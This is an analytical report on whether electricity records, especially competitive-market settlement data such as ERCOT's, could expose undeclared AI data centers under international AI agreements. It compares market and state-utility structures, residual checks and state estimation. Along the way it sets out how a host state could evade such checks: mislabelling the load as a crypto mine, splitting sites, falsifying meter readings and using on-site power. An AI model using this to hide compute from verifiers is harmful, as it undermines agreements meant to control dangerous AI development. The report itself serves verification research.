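# Competitive electricity markets and state-run utilities: where can power records be trusted to reveal hidden AI computing?

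## What electricity records can show about AI computing

A power system produces electricity records as it runs. Power stations log their output, network companies meter the flow through their substations, retailers bill their customers, and a control room continuously logs supply against demand. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would also use these records to find large data centers that a country has not declared. The country whose records are examined is the host state, and the foreign government or international body that examines them is the verifier.

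In some countries, one state company owns the power stations, the wires and the customer accounts, so it keeps the electricity records. In others, dozens of generators, traders and network companies hold figures on the same electricity and pay each other based on those figures. The claim at issue is that a host state would find these scattered records much harder to falsify than those of a single state company.

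*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban AI training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done) and to move AI chips into monitored buildings. Such agreements fail if a party keeps a large stock of chips elsewhere, which is why power use is of interest. Chips travel in crates and look like any other computer equipment from a distance, but the power they use is harder to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that is the standard reference in this literature, draws 700 watts, and a site with tens of thousands of them needs high-voltage lines of a kind visible even in public satellite images.

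### From megawatts to chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW per chip. Both figures exceed the 700 watts drawn by the chip itself because the servers, networking and cooling need power too.

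The rest of this report uses the same test load, an undeclared data center that draws a steady 100 MW. On those two figures, it holds roughly 77,000 to 100,000 H100s. It uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, about as much as 90,000 American homes. It is also a serious violation, because by Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 100,000 H100s reach the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours, and 77,000 reach it in less than four. A verifier with power records is therefore unlikely to catch a single run in progress, but it may be able to find the data center, which keeps drawing power for months.

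The conversion from power to computing changes as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times. At that rate, the computing that needs 100 MW today would need about 39 MW in two years and 24 MW in three. The H100 dates from 2022, so a host state with newer chips would probably get much more computing from 100 MW than an estimate based on the H100.

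Power records can't reveal clusters below a certain size. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted covers any cluster of more than 16 H100s, which would draw about 20 kW, too little to pick out of a grid. A site of 1,000 H100s draws about 1 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that large hospitals, hotels and cold stores do the same. A state could exploit this by splitting its chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, training a model together over long-distance links. Each site would need about 6 MW, which they think is too little to give it away. National consumption would still rise by the full amount, but no single customer would look unusual. They conclude that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, though they allow that searching may work for sites above 50,000 chips. The test load,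 100 MW at one site, is above that threshold, so it favours power records. If the argument for markets fails there, it will also fail when the same load is split among seventeen sites of 6 MW each.

### What a grid reading leaves out

A grid company's data usually comes as averages over five minutes, fifteen minutes or an hour, which show how large a load is and how it varies over the day. A data center's load is fairly distinctive because it stays high and flat through the night, when offices and shops are closed. But other loads are flat too. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, and they cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW per mine, with single sites up to 500 MW. A 100 MW load is conspicuous in any country, but its size alone isn't enough to identify it as an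 AI data center.

The easiest way to falsify records of the test load is to lie about what the customer does and leave the megawatts unchanged. If the host state reports the load as a 100 MW aluminium smelter, the meters will all agree, so comparing one company's readings with another's would never expose the lie. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has refitted it.

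More frequent power readings could reveal AI training without a site visit. During training, thousands of chips compute together, then pause to exchange results about once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. It caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data each, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no attempt to hide them. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detector caught about a third of the runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Ordinary grid data can't show the rhythm because a five-minute average smooths out about 300 cycles.

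Even the fast meter has limits. All the power traces in the main tests were simulated because facility-scale measurements are proprietary, and Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their own model of a data center's power draw when it answers users' requests instead of training. The detector also responds to any regular cycle of the right speed, and running a finished model over a large batch of inputs may produce one. More important here, the verifier has to own the meter and install it at a site it already knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists power meters among the sensors a verifier could install in known data centers, and treats finding hidden ones as a separate task. Grid records can help find hidden data centers, but determining what happens inside them takes a fast meter or an inspector.

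### Three ways to organise a power sector

Generation produces electricity, transmission carries it over long distances at high voltage, distribution delivers it to most customers at lower voltage, and retail sells it and bills customers. A site as large as the test load would often connect directly to the high-voltage network. A system operator keeps supply and demand equal from minute to minute, and a regulator sets the rules for the companies and enforces them.

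A vertically integrated utility does all of this within its own area, except for regulation. The test load would leave traces in the utility's plant logs, substation meters and billing system, and the same management would control all three.

In a single-buyer system, a state company buys all the power that generators produce and resells it. The generators, which may be private, keep careful records of what they sell because their income depends on those records. They could contradict the state company about total supply, but they do not know who used the power.

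In a competitive market, generators sell to retailers, traders and large customers, and network companies carry the power for a fee. The law usually requires some separation of networks from generation and sales, known as unbundling, so that network owners cannot favour their own power stations. The test load would need a supplier to buy 100 MW for it in every hour, a network company to bill it for the connection, and a system operator to plan around it. These parties have a reason to dispute each other's figures because meter readings are turned into payments, a process called settlement.

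State ownership and vertical integration can each exist without the other. Statkraft belongs to the Norwegian state and sells its power in the competitive Nordic market, while Georgia Power, in the American South, is a vertically integrated utility that belongs to private shareholders. Integration affects how many organisations record the same electricity, and ownership affects how many of them a government can simply instruct. A verifier wants independent record-holders, meaning organisations that the falsifying party cannot order to change their figures. A market of five state companies might have five records of the test load but no independent record-holder. A private monopoly may well refuse an order to lie, but if it complies, there may be nobody else with a full account of the load.

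### Lying, refusing and not measuring

A host state can falsify its records, for example by deleting the test load from its list of customers and adding 100 MW to its reported line losses. It can also withhold true figures from the verifier, perhaps under a secrecy law. Sometimes nobody outside the data center collects the figures at all, as can happen with on-site generation, where power is made and used at the data center without passing through the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale.

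Having many record-holders helps mostly against falsification, because their figures can contradict one another. It helps less against withholding, because one secrecy law can bind forty companies as easily as one, although forty companies would probably leak more. But withholding leaves a gap that the verifier can notice, and Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. Having more companies in the market doesn't help if no one has taken the reading.

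It also matters who is hiding the data center. Scher and colleagues distinguish between a government that looks for undeclared chips within its own borders and other governments that need to know it has not hidden any itself. Suppose a private firm runs the test load and tells its government that it is mining cryptocurrency. An integrated utility makes the government's search easier, because one company can list every flat load above 10 MW from one billing system. In a competitive market, the government might have to send the same request to many retailers and network companies, each with its own formats and duties of confidentiality to customers.

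An integrated utility's central control of its records is convenient, but it becomes dangerous when the government owns the test load and a foreign verifier is looking for it. One instruction to head office could make the plant logs, meter readings and bills all agree on a false account. A country could therefore be very good at using power data to police its own companies while being very hard for outsiders to check with the same data. Arguments about "transparent" power sectors tend to confuse domestic policing with outside verification.

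For clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as somewhat useful but not reliable for a government searching its own territory, and very useful for international verification. The higher international rating makes more sense for physical evidence than for records, since in the international case the host state has both a motive and the means to falsify its records. Most of their discussion concerns physical evidence, namely transmission lines and substations that a satellite can photograph without anyone's permission.

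### How much the claim asserts

The strong version of the claim about markets is that they make falsifying power records nearly impossible, because too many parties hold overlapping figures for any government to make all the figures agree. A weaker version is that a market only raises the number of people and organisations who must cooperate in a lie.

The strong form of the claim requires several conditions to all hold. The data center must take its power from the grid. The record-holders must be independent of the government, and their figures must overlap closely enough that 100 MW could not go unnoticed. The verifier must have access to more than one set of records. The deception must also be about the amount of power, because comparing figures cannot reveal that an accurate meter reading has a false label. The weak form requires only that a second organisation would have to join the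 deception, and it leaves open how many would be needed in total.

Existing proposals do not settle which form is right, and they disagree about whether power monitoring requires the host state's help. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring as a way to find hidden computing. They say that it requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an unwilling state. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, instead class it among the methods that a country can use without anyone's consent, because the country could steal grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. They warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that the host state could evade detection by masking the data center's consumption or putting the data center inside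 a power plant. Scher and colleagues are the least concerned about access. They expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

That is believable for a state with nothing to hide, but a state running the test load would regard its power data as very sensitive. The precedent that Wasil and colleagues offer has a similar weakness. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and used the discrepancies to suggest that officials exaggerated the growth. This comparison depends on accurate energy figures, which officials who inflated growth may have had little reason to falsify. Under an AI agreement, a state hiding its computing would have a reason to falsify its electricity figures.

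Espionage (Wasil and colleagues' term) and cooperation (Koopmanschap and Barten's term) both depend on how many organisations hold the data, because each extra organisation is another one to steal from or ask. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless treat "the utility" as a single party that either helps or does not. They also state that they have not modelled how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, where the difference between one state utility and forty separate companies would matter most.

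## Who records each megawatt-hour

In a month of 730 hours, the test load uses 73,000 MWh, which costs $3.65 million at an assumed price of $50 per MWh. In a competitive market, this money passes through several companies on its way to the power stations, and each keeps an account of what it bought, sold or carried. Some of these accounts rest on a separate measurement, but others only copy another company's figure, so they don't protect a verifier if that figure is false.

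Texas is the example here because its settlement rules are public and very detailed. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the power system for most of the state and also runs settlement there. The *Nodal Monthly Report* (2026) from Potomac Economics, the firm that monitors this market, lists average demand in May 2026 as 56,274 MW. The test load would add less than 0.2% to that.

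### From fuel to the customer's meter

Suppose a gas-fired power station supplies the extra 100 MW. Nobody can trace electricity from one station to one customer, because all stations feed the same grid, but some station has to burn more fuel. A modern gas plant uses roughly 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh, so the test load needs about 510,000 million Btu in the month. A pipeline company meters the gas entering the plant and a supplier bills for it, but neither learns who used the power.

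ERCOT closely oversees the power station's output meter because the generator earns money on every MWh it delivers. Under ERCOT's metering rules, *Section 10* (2025), the company that owns the local transmission or distribution lines installs and maintains this meter and a back-up at the same point, and the generator doesn't control it. ERCOT collects the readings itself, typically every day. It also issues numbered seals for the meters, and ERCOT-trained inspectors test the meters every year. ERCOT's *Section 11* (2024), on data handling, adds automatic checks, such as comparing the main meter with the back-up and the sum of the 15-minute readings with the meter's running total. ERCOT's *2025 Protocol Library* lists revisions to both sections in December 2025, so some details may have changed.

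The control room keeps another record of the same output. ERCOT sends each generator a target about every five minutes, and ERCOT's *Section 9* (2026), on settlement and billing, includes charges for generators that miss their targets. A generator that misstated its output would therefore have to explain a gap between its target and its meter reading.

The meter at the data center gets much less scrutiny. The wires company measures the site's use at its substation every 15 minutes, which gives 2,920 readings of 25 MWh for the test load in the month. The company checks the readings itself before sending them to ERCOT, which it must do at least monthly. ERCOT checks that the right wires company submitted the readings and follows up on accounts with no data for 38 days, but it does not validate or correct the figures. It then forwards them to the retailer.

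The wires company, ERCOT and the retailer all hold figures for the test load, but those figures all come from one meter that the wires company controls. If the wires company falsified the readings before sending them, the other two would hold the same false figures. The retailer has the right to attend a test of the meter, but it would need some reason to ask for one.

Another ERCOT rule could make the test load harder to notice. A customer above 1 MW may split its metered use into up to four accounts and buy from a different retailer for each. ERCOT receives the readings for each account but not those of the master meter. The test load could then look like four 25 MW customers, and only the wires company would routinely see the total. Grid planners would still know about the site. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Protocol Revisions* (2025) describes rules, in force since 15 December 2025, that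 require a special connection study for any site of 75 MW or more and set standards for identifying sites of 25 MW or more in ERCOT's grid model. Both thresholds apply to the whole site, however many accounts the customer opens.

### Purchases, imbalances and statements

Retailers in Texas have generally bought their electricity through contracts with generators and power marketers since retail competition began in 2002, according to a state appeals court ruling published by Justia. A scheduling entity, a company that deals with ERCOT on the retailer's behalf, handles the transactions. The retailer then bills the data center each month for the energy and for the wires company's delivery charges.

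Purchases never match consumption exactly, so ERCOT settles the difference through imbalance charges. If the retailer buys 90 MW for an hour in which the test load uses 100 MW, it is 10 MWh short and owes ERCOT $500 at a price of $50 per MWh. Prices can rise far higher when supply is scarce. RTO Insider, a trade publication, gives ERCOT's cap on offers as $5,000 per MWh. At that price, the same shortfall would cost $50,000, and a retailer that bought no power for the test load would owe $500,000. Retailers therefore have a strong reason to know how much their large customers use.

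ERCOT sets out these charges in a statement for each day's real-time trading. It issues the first version five days later, a "final" version after 55 days and a "true-up" after 180 days. If a reading is missing, ERCOT can estimate it. For a steady industrial customer, it usually uses the reading from the same weekday in the most recent week with data. ERCOT normally waits to issue the true-up until it has validated readings from 99% of the large business accounts that require interval meters, but it can't wait more than a year.

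Participants must pay on the due date even if they dispute the amount. They have ten business days after the true-up to object, and can object only to what has changed since the previous statement. After that, the statement binds them unless ERCOT reissues it, which its board can order at any time. A participant that loses a dispute can go to arbitration or mediation, and has 35 days after that process to complain to the state regulator, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Courts Constrain Any Appeal of ERCOT Board Action*. The ruling published by Justia came from a settlement dispute that went through the regulator and a trial court before reaching the appeals court.

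| Step | Who writes the record | How often | Who gets a copy | How long it can be corrected | Who loses money if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel purchase | Gas supplier and pipeline company | Daily readings, monthly bill | Power station | By contract, often two years | Supplier or power station |
| Generator meter | ERCOT, from a meter the wires company maintains | Every 15 minutes | Generator, its scheduling entity, wires company | Normally 180 days | Generator if too low, retailers if too high |
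| Dispatch instruction | ERCOT | About every 5 minutes | Generator's scheduling entity | Normally 180 days for the resulting charges | Generator |
| Substation meter | Wires company | Every 15 minutes, sent at least monthly | ERCOT and the retailer | Normally 180 days | Other retailers if too low, the customer or its retailer if too high |
| Retailer's purchase | Retailer and seller, separately | For each contract and delivery period | Scheduling entities, and ERCOT for scheduled trades | By contract | Buyer or seller |
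| Customer bill | Retailer | Monthly | Customer | By contract and consumer rules | Retailer if too low, customer if too high |
| Imbalance charge | ERCOT | Every 15 minutes | Scheduling entity | Normally 180 days | The retailer or generator charged |
| Settlement statement | ERCOT | After 5, 55 and 180 days | The participant it bills or pays | Disputes until 10 business days after the true-up | The participant it bills or pays |
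| Audit | Meter inspectors and outside accountants | Yearly | ERCOT for meters, owners and lenders for accounts | By retest or restated accounts | Owners and lenders |
| Regulator's filing | ERCOT and the companies | Mostly yearly | Regulator, and partly the public | By amended filing | The company that filed, if fined |

ERCOT's rules don't govern fuel contracts, customer bills or company accounts, so those entries describe ordinary commercial practice.

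Changing a record late can affect people outside the market. In October 2024, ERCOT's board corrected prices for three days in August. Nodal Exchange's *Final Settlement Price Revision for Certain August 2024 ERCOT Futures* (2024) shows that the futures exchange then had to revise its own settlements and move money between its traders. A government would therefore struggle to alter past prices quietly. But ERCOT calculates prices during the day, without waiting for customers' settlement readings, so a later change to the test load's readings would alter other companies' charges but not prices. It would also be one of many routine corrections.

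### Who pays for a missing load

Suppose the wires company leaves the test load out of the data it sends. Generators still expect payment for the electricity they produced. Under ERCOT's rules (2021), the operator must be revenue-neutral in every settlement interval, so it can't absorb the $3.65 million, and other market participants have to pay it.

ERCOT calculates the amount by subtracting recorded consumption and estimated losses from total supply. It calls the difference "unaccounted-for energy", its version of a balance residual, and adds it to the other retailers' accounts. The missing load would cost about 9 cents per MWh if spread evenly over the 41 million MWh that Texas used in a month like May 2026. A retailer with a tenth of the market would pay about $365,000 a month for electricity that its customers did not use.

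ERCOT spreads the cost unevenly. It gives a weight of 1 to small customers without interval meters, 0.5 to interval-metered customers at lower voltage, and 0.1 to interval-metered customers on the high-voltage network. Municipal utilities and cooperatives that take interval-metered power at high voltage get a weight of zero. Retailers that supply big industrial sites therefore pay the least per MWh, although they probably have the staff best able to spot an unusual 100 MW load.

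The test load's own retailer might even gain. If it had bought the 100 MW in advance and the readings were zero, it would appear to have 100 MWh left over each hour, and ERCOT would credit it about $5,000 for them. Its competitors would pay for this, which gives them a reason to object that no department of a single utility would have.

This incentive is weaker than it looks from the total. For the retailer with a tenth of the market, $365,000 is about 0.18% of what its electricity costs at $50 per MWh. The retailer also can't see where the extra charge comes from, because each market participant has access only to its own data, the data of the companies it represents, and some totals, such as the load on each wires company's network. ERCOT's *Shadow Settlement Instruction Guides* explain how the charge for unaccounted-for energy works, but a retailer can't recompute the total without its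 competitors' meter readings. A retailer must also support any dispute with enough evidence, and it has none about a meter it doesn't know exists.

A collective investigation would have a better chance. ERCOT publishes a yearly report on the volume, cost and any known causes of unaccounted-for energy (UFE), and a committee of market participants can set up a task force to investigate further. The causes are often ordinary. ENMAX, a utility in Alberta, lists inaccurate meters, errors in estimated losses and possible theft in its *UFE reasonableness exception report*. The test load would at first look like another ordinary cause.

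A foreign verifier would know less than the retailers do. *16 Tex. Admin. Code § 25.506* requires ERCOT to publish aggregated figures after two days and forbids it to disclose competitively sensitive consumption data. But ERCOT's *Section 1* (2026) provides for disclosing protected information to state and federal regulators, so the host state has a way to get detailed records that a foreign verifier lacks.

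### A load that pays its bill

All of this assumes that someone loses money on the power. If the host state instead falsely labels the test load as, say, a cryptocurrency mine and pays its bill, unaccounted-for energy doesn't rise. The test load's hardware would have cost around $2 billion at $25,000 a chip, so paying a monthly power bill of $3.65 million is a comparatively cheap way to avoid a dispute.

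An unrecorded load leaves a gap that costs other companies money, but mislabelling a load doesn't create one. This seriously weakens the case for markets, because settlement exists to get payments right, and payments don't depend on what a customer does with its electricity. ERCOT groups consumption for settlement by retailer, scheduling entity, wires company, location, load profile type and expected losses, none of which would distinguish AI training from cryptocurrency mining or ordinary cloud computing.

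The customer's business does matter to grid planners. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) reports that ERCOT was tracking about 226 GW of requests from large loads. Data centers made up 72.9% of this and cryptocurrency mines 8.8%, or about 20 GW. A false request for a 100 MW mine would therefore sit among the equivalent of 200 such mines. A false request for an ordinary commercial data center would be even less conspicuous, among some 165 GW of others. Many of these projects may never be built, but with so many requests in the queue, one more of this size would attract little attention.

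The load's behaviour might still show that the site isn't a mine. Cryptocurrency mines often shut down when electricity costs more than the coins they earn, while a government in a hurry would probably keep its training run going. The wires company and the retailer could both see from the 15-minute readings that this "mine" kept running through hours when the price was $5,000 per MWh. They might find that strange, but the customer has paid, so neither has a claim to file. A verifier would find out only by asking them or if they volunteered the information.

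### The same month in an integrated utility

A vertically integrated utility still buys gas from a supplier, unless it owns the gas field. It also keeps plant logs, substation readings and customer bills. Much of the equipment that produces these records could be identical to the equipment in Texas.

When one utility both generates and retails power, there are no records of trade between firms for that power. The generation department doesn't sell it to the retail department, so there is no purchase contract with a seller's copy and a buyer's copy. At most, the accountants enter an internal transfer. Departments don't bill each other for imbalances or exchange settlement statements, so no other company has to check the figures by a deadline or lose money.

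If the billing department leaves out the test load, the utility's recorded losses rise by 73,000 MWh. The direct cost is the extra fuel, about $1.5 million a month at an assumed gas price of $3 per million Btu. The utility can spread that cost across its other customers through its tariffs, or its owner can accept a lower profit. No customer sees a separate charge for the missing power. An engineer responsible for reducing losses or an internal auditor may well notice the increase, but both report to managers who can tell them to ignore it. An outside regulator reviewing the utility's fuel costs could ask about it, if the regulator was independent of whoever gave the order.

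Some organisations of this kind exist inside the Texas market. Municipal utilities and cooperatives there did not have to open their areas to competing retailers, and many of them both run the local wires and sell the power. ERCOT settles with them using meter readings taken where their networks meet the wider grid. If the test load were inside a city utility's area, the city would have to pay for the extra 73,000 MWh whether or not the load appeared on its customer list. There would still be a reading of the area's total outside the utility, but individual customers' readings could stay within it. A utility that covers a whole country connects to other networks only where its lines cross the border.

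Outsiders also hold records that don't depend on how the power sector is organised. A gas supplier knows how much fuel it delivered, although a state with its own coal mines or hydroelectric dams may not need a private supplier. Turbine makers often service the machines they sell, and many monitor operating hours and output remotely. Lenders receive audited accounts and, for a newly financed power station, often engineers' reports on how much it generates. These records describe production, so they could support a claim that a country generated more electricity than it admitted, but they would not show where the electricity went.

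The maker of a data center's transformers knows the capacity of the equipment it supplied, and usually the site too, because transformers of this size are heavy and need specialised delivery and installation. But a transformer's capacity is only an upper limit on the load it serves, and if a state makes its own transformers, no foreign company would hold even that record.

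## Checking the records against one another

A grid stores very little electricity, so the amount that enters any area in an hour must equal the amount that leaves it or turns into heat there. This holds for a whole country or a single town:

*generation + imports = consumption + losses + exports*

Operators mostly estimate losses, the electricity that lines and transformers turn into heat. If a country generates 49 GW, imports 1 GW, exports 0.5 GW and loses 2.5 GW, its customers must be using 47 GW. If its records list only 46.9 GW of consumption, the balance residual is 100 MW, the size of the test load.

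A separate equation applies to every line between two areas:

*flow from A to B, as A reports it = flow from A to B, as B reports it*

If different organisations run A and B, both would have to agree on a false figure for this line. The balance within A is weaker evidence because one organisation may supply every figure in it.

Real records rarely satisfy either equation exactly. Meters have small errors, reports go missing, and neighbours may measure at different ends of a line. A verifier therefore has to know how large the discrepancies from such causes can be before treating a discrepancy as evidence of a hidden load.

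### How far honest records disagree

In the United States, 68 regional grid organisations report their hourly generation, demand and exchanges to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. These reports often conflict. *A physics-informed data reconciliation framework for real-time electricity and emissions tracking* (de Chalendar and Benson, 2021) presents a program to make them consistent.

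Their program first discards implausible values, including any more than four standard deviations from the ten-day average, and fills the gaps with estimates from nearby days. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes all the equations hold. Supply and demand must balance in every region, the output of coal, gas, wind and other sources must add up to total generation, and neighbouring regions must report the same flow between them.

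The program finds the "smallest" corrections by least squares, which means it squares each correction, multiplies the square by a weight, and minimises the total. Suppose A reports sending 1,000 MW to B, and B reports receiving 900 MW. With equal weights, the corrected figure is 950 MW, because two corrections of 50 MW have a smaller sum of squares than one of 100 MW. If A's figure has four times the weight of B's, the corrected figure is 980 MW. De Chalendar and Benson set each weight in inverse proportion to the figure's usual size, so large figures absorb larger corrections.

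The measured corrections cover the 39 regions with the most demand, from July 2018 to January 2021. In Texas, every hourly correction fell between −400 and +300 MWh, which is small for a system that size but several times the test load. Corrections in the regions of Florida Power & Light and the Tennessee Valley Authority were almost always no more than 1% of median demand. The mid-Atlantic market, PJM, sometimes needed corrections of almost 10,000 MWh in an hour. In California's market, the typical correction to generation was at least 2,000 MWh for most of the period from October 2019 to August 2020.

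These results don't favour markets. Florida Power & Light is a vertically integrated utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to the federal government, yet their figures balanced better than those of PJM or California. This probably reflects careful reporting, which may be easier for a single company than for a market with hundreds of participants. A verifier that treated a small residual as a sign of honesty would rate some of the most centralised record-holders highest.

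Records kept by separate companies can reveal contradictions, as they did in Arizona. The Salt River Project typically reported exchanges of 3,000 to 4,000 MW with its neighbour, Arizona Public Service, which reported 0 to 1,000 MW for the same exchanges. The gap was at least 20 times the test load and was visible in public data. In June 2020, Arizona Public Service's figures moved close to its neighbour's, which suggests that its earlier ones were wrong. If one company had reported for both areas, there would have been no contradiction to find. But the contradiction lasted for much of the study period with no sign that anybody was hiding anything, so a verifier could not treat every disagreement of this size as a violation.

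### Why cleaned data can hide a load

The program cannot determine which of two conflicting reports is true. In Arizona, it changed both until they matched. If generation is 50,000 MW, recorded consumption plus losses is 49,900 MW, and the program has only those two totals, it would raise the consumption figure and lower the generation figure by about 50 MW each. The totals would then match, and the only trace of the test load would be in the list of corrections.

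Most users want the reconciled data. *What are the real implications for CO2 as generation from renewables increases?* (2024), a study of power-plant emissions in Texas and California, uses it because it has no unrealistic generation values and the missing ones are estimated. A verifier, however, needs the raw reports and the corrections, because a correction that stays near 100 MW month after month may be a real customer's demand.

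The choice of weights also affects where an error ends up. Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone*, tested several methods on synthetic European grids whose true values they knew, adding random errors with standard deviations of roughly 50 to 300 MW. On a six-zone grid, reconciliation with de Chalendar and Benson's weights raised the typical error from 146 MW to 287 MW, because the method pushed much of the imbalance into consumption. The typical error in consumption rose from about 150 MW to 730 MW, which is a problem for a verifier looking for hidden consumption. However, de Chalendar and Benson designed the weights for US data, in which errors grow with the size of the region, whereas the synthetic errors did not.

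Pirlet and colleagues' method learns from past reports how generation, consumption and flows in different zones usually vary together. It reduced the typical error to 100 MW on the six-zone grid and 79 MW on a 35-zone grid. Even the best method they tested left hourly errors close to the size of the test load.

Reconciliation is more useful against a host state that withholds a figure. When de Chalendar and Benson deleted several days of California's demand data, their program closely reconstructed them from older data and the other figures. Pirlet and colleagues hid all generation in six zones but left consumption and border flows visible, and every method recovered each zone's total to within 360 to 610 MW. Withholding the generation total therefore doesn't keep it secret if the government publishes everything else, although an error of that size could still conceal several test loads.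 Both experiments also assume that nobody has falsified the remaining figures.

### Unaccounted-for energy

A balance can reveal a missing customer only if someone adds up the customers' meters. Pirlet and colleagues note that consumption in Europe is calculated from generation and exchanges. When consumption is simply supply minus exports, the account always balances, and the consumption figure includes the test load without showing it separately.

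Unaccounted-for energy, the residual that ERCOT charges to retailers, is a better test because it uses metered consumption. It can be negative, since an operator that overestimates losses will appear to have delivered more electricity than it received. ERCOT's *UFE Analysis Reports* go back to 2002 and give each year's total as a percentage of load.

ERCOT (2026) puts consumption in Texas at more than 488 million MWh in 2025. The test load would use 876,000 MWh a year, so leaving it out of the customer data would raise the yearly percentage by about 0.18 points. ERCOT publishes each report by the end of April, so a load that appeared in January 2026 would first affect a report in spring 2027. By then, 100,000 H100s could have done thousands of times the computing that Scher and colleagues propose as the limit for one training run.

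Australia publishes more detailed figures more often. *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports*, from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), breaks the residual down by local area in four-week blocks. In August 2026, AEMO released data for weeks 25 to 28 of that year, about six weeks after the block ended, along with revised figures for the last four weeks of 2025. AEMO also sets benchmarks for each area and looks for the causes of the residual. This work is meant to help the market reduce unaccounted-for energy, but a verifier could use the data to look for an area whose residual had suddenly risen.

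### Where 100 MW becomes visible

The size of the area matters more than the quality of the meters. Suppose a system has 50 GW of demand, slightly less than the Texas average of about 56 GW in 2025, and the residual is 1% of demand everywhere.

| Area | Demand | Residual at 1% | Test load as a multiple of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 50,000 MW | 500 MW | 0.2 |
| Region | 10,000 MW | 100 MW | 1 |
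| City | 2,000 MW | 20 MW | 5 |
| Substation | 50 MW | 0.5 MW | 200 |

The test load raises the residual in the national total from 500 MW to 600 MW, which an operator could easily blame on a poor estimate of losses. At a substation that the host state has declared to serve 50 MW, the same load raises the reading to 150 MW, three times the declared figure and more than any plausible meter error could explain.

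A verifier that relied on substations would need much more data, because a 50 GW system has about 1,000 substations of this size, each with its own declared load and variation. Suppose honest readings differ from the declared figures with a standard deviation of 10 MW. An alarm set at two standard deviations would go off at about 23 honest substations in every round of checks. If the errors follow a bell curve, an alarm set at five standard deviations, or 50 MW, would almost never go off by chance, and the test load would still exceed it by a wide margin. Real errors produce more extreme values than a bell curve does, but the verifier could raise the threshold further and still detect the test load.

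Grid operators already make a comparison of this kind for individual sites. ERCOT (2025) had approved large loads totalling 7,502 MW to start drawing power. It compared this with the highest consumption it observed at each site in October 2025, which totalled 4,126 MW. A site approved for 50 MW that drew 150 MW would stand out. But the comparison only covers sites that applied for approval, and it would not flag a customer that grew into its own unused allowance. Across all sites, the unused allowance totals 3,376 MW, or nearly 34 test loads.

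### What averaging can and cannot do

A verifier that has only national totals could try averaging them over time, which partly cancels random errors but preserves a steady 100 MW load. For *n* independent readings, each with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√*n*.

Suppose the hourly residual has a standard deviation of 500 MW. If the hours are independent, the average over a 720-hour month has a standard error of 500/√720, or about 19 MW. The test load would then shift the monthly average by more than five standard errors, which would be convincing if the verifier knew what the average should be.

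Hourly errors tend to be correlated, though, because a faulty meter or a bad weather estimate often affects many hours in a row. Pirlet and colleagues say that real reporting errors follow this pattern. If the month contains only 30 independent values, one for each day, the standard error is 500/√30, or about 91 MW, and the test load is barely larger than that. In a simple model where each hour's error carries over partly into the next, a correlation of 0.92 between neighbouring hours, which isn't an extreme assumption, reduces 720 readings to the equivalent of 30. At that rate, the verifier would need about 225 days of data to bring the standard error down to a third of the test load.

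Averaging does not remove a constant error. If the operator estimates losses at 5% of supply and the true figure is 4.8%, the error in a 50 GW system is 100 MW in every hour, and it stays that large when averaged over a year. Pirlet and colleagues warn that their method cannot remove the biases in grid operators' figures.

A verifier could compare the months before and after a suspected data center started up, since a constant error would appear in both and cancel out. Because both averages are uncertain, the standard error rises from 91 MW to 129 MW with 30 independent values on each side. The comparison also fails if the test load was already running when the records began, because the load would cancel out too. An agreement that required several years of past data would help, provided the host state hadn't prepared those records with the agreement in mind.

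### State estimation

Grid operators have a more demanding check than adding up totals, called state estimation. They need to know the flow on every major line, partly to avoid overloading any of them, and individual meters can fail. So they collect more measurements than they need and calculate the set of flows that best fits the measurements.

It draws on the physics of the network as well as the balance of energy. When two routes connect a power station to a city, the power divides between them in proportions that depend on the electrical properties of the lines. A load at one substation therefore changes the flow on lines some distance away. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) writes the relationship as

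*z = Hθ + e*

where *z* is the list of meter readings, *θ* is the list of unknowns that determine the flows, *e* is the measurement error, and *H* describes the network and the position of the meters. With *n* unknowns, the operator needs at least *n* readings, and any beyond that are redundant.

Redundant readings let the operator find bad data. The operator subtracts the readings that the best fit implies from the actual ones to get differences called residuals. Small residuals are normal. *Differentially Private Communication of Measurement Anomalies in the Smart Grid* (2024) describes data as bad when the mismatch is larger than ordinary measurement noise would explain. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), operators often use a chi-square test, which adds up the squared residuals, to decide whether there is any bad data.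 To find the meter responsible, they look for the largest residual after adjusting for each meter's expected error, then remove that reading and repeat the calculation.

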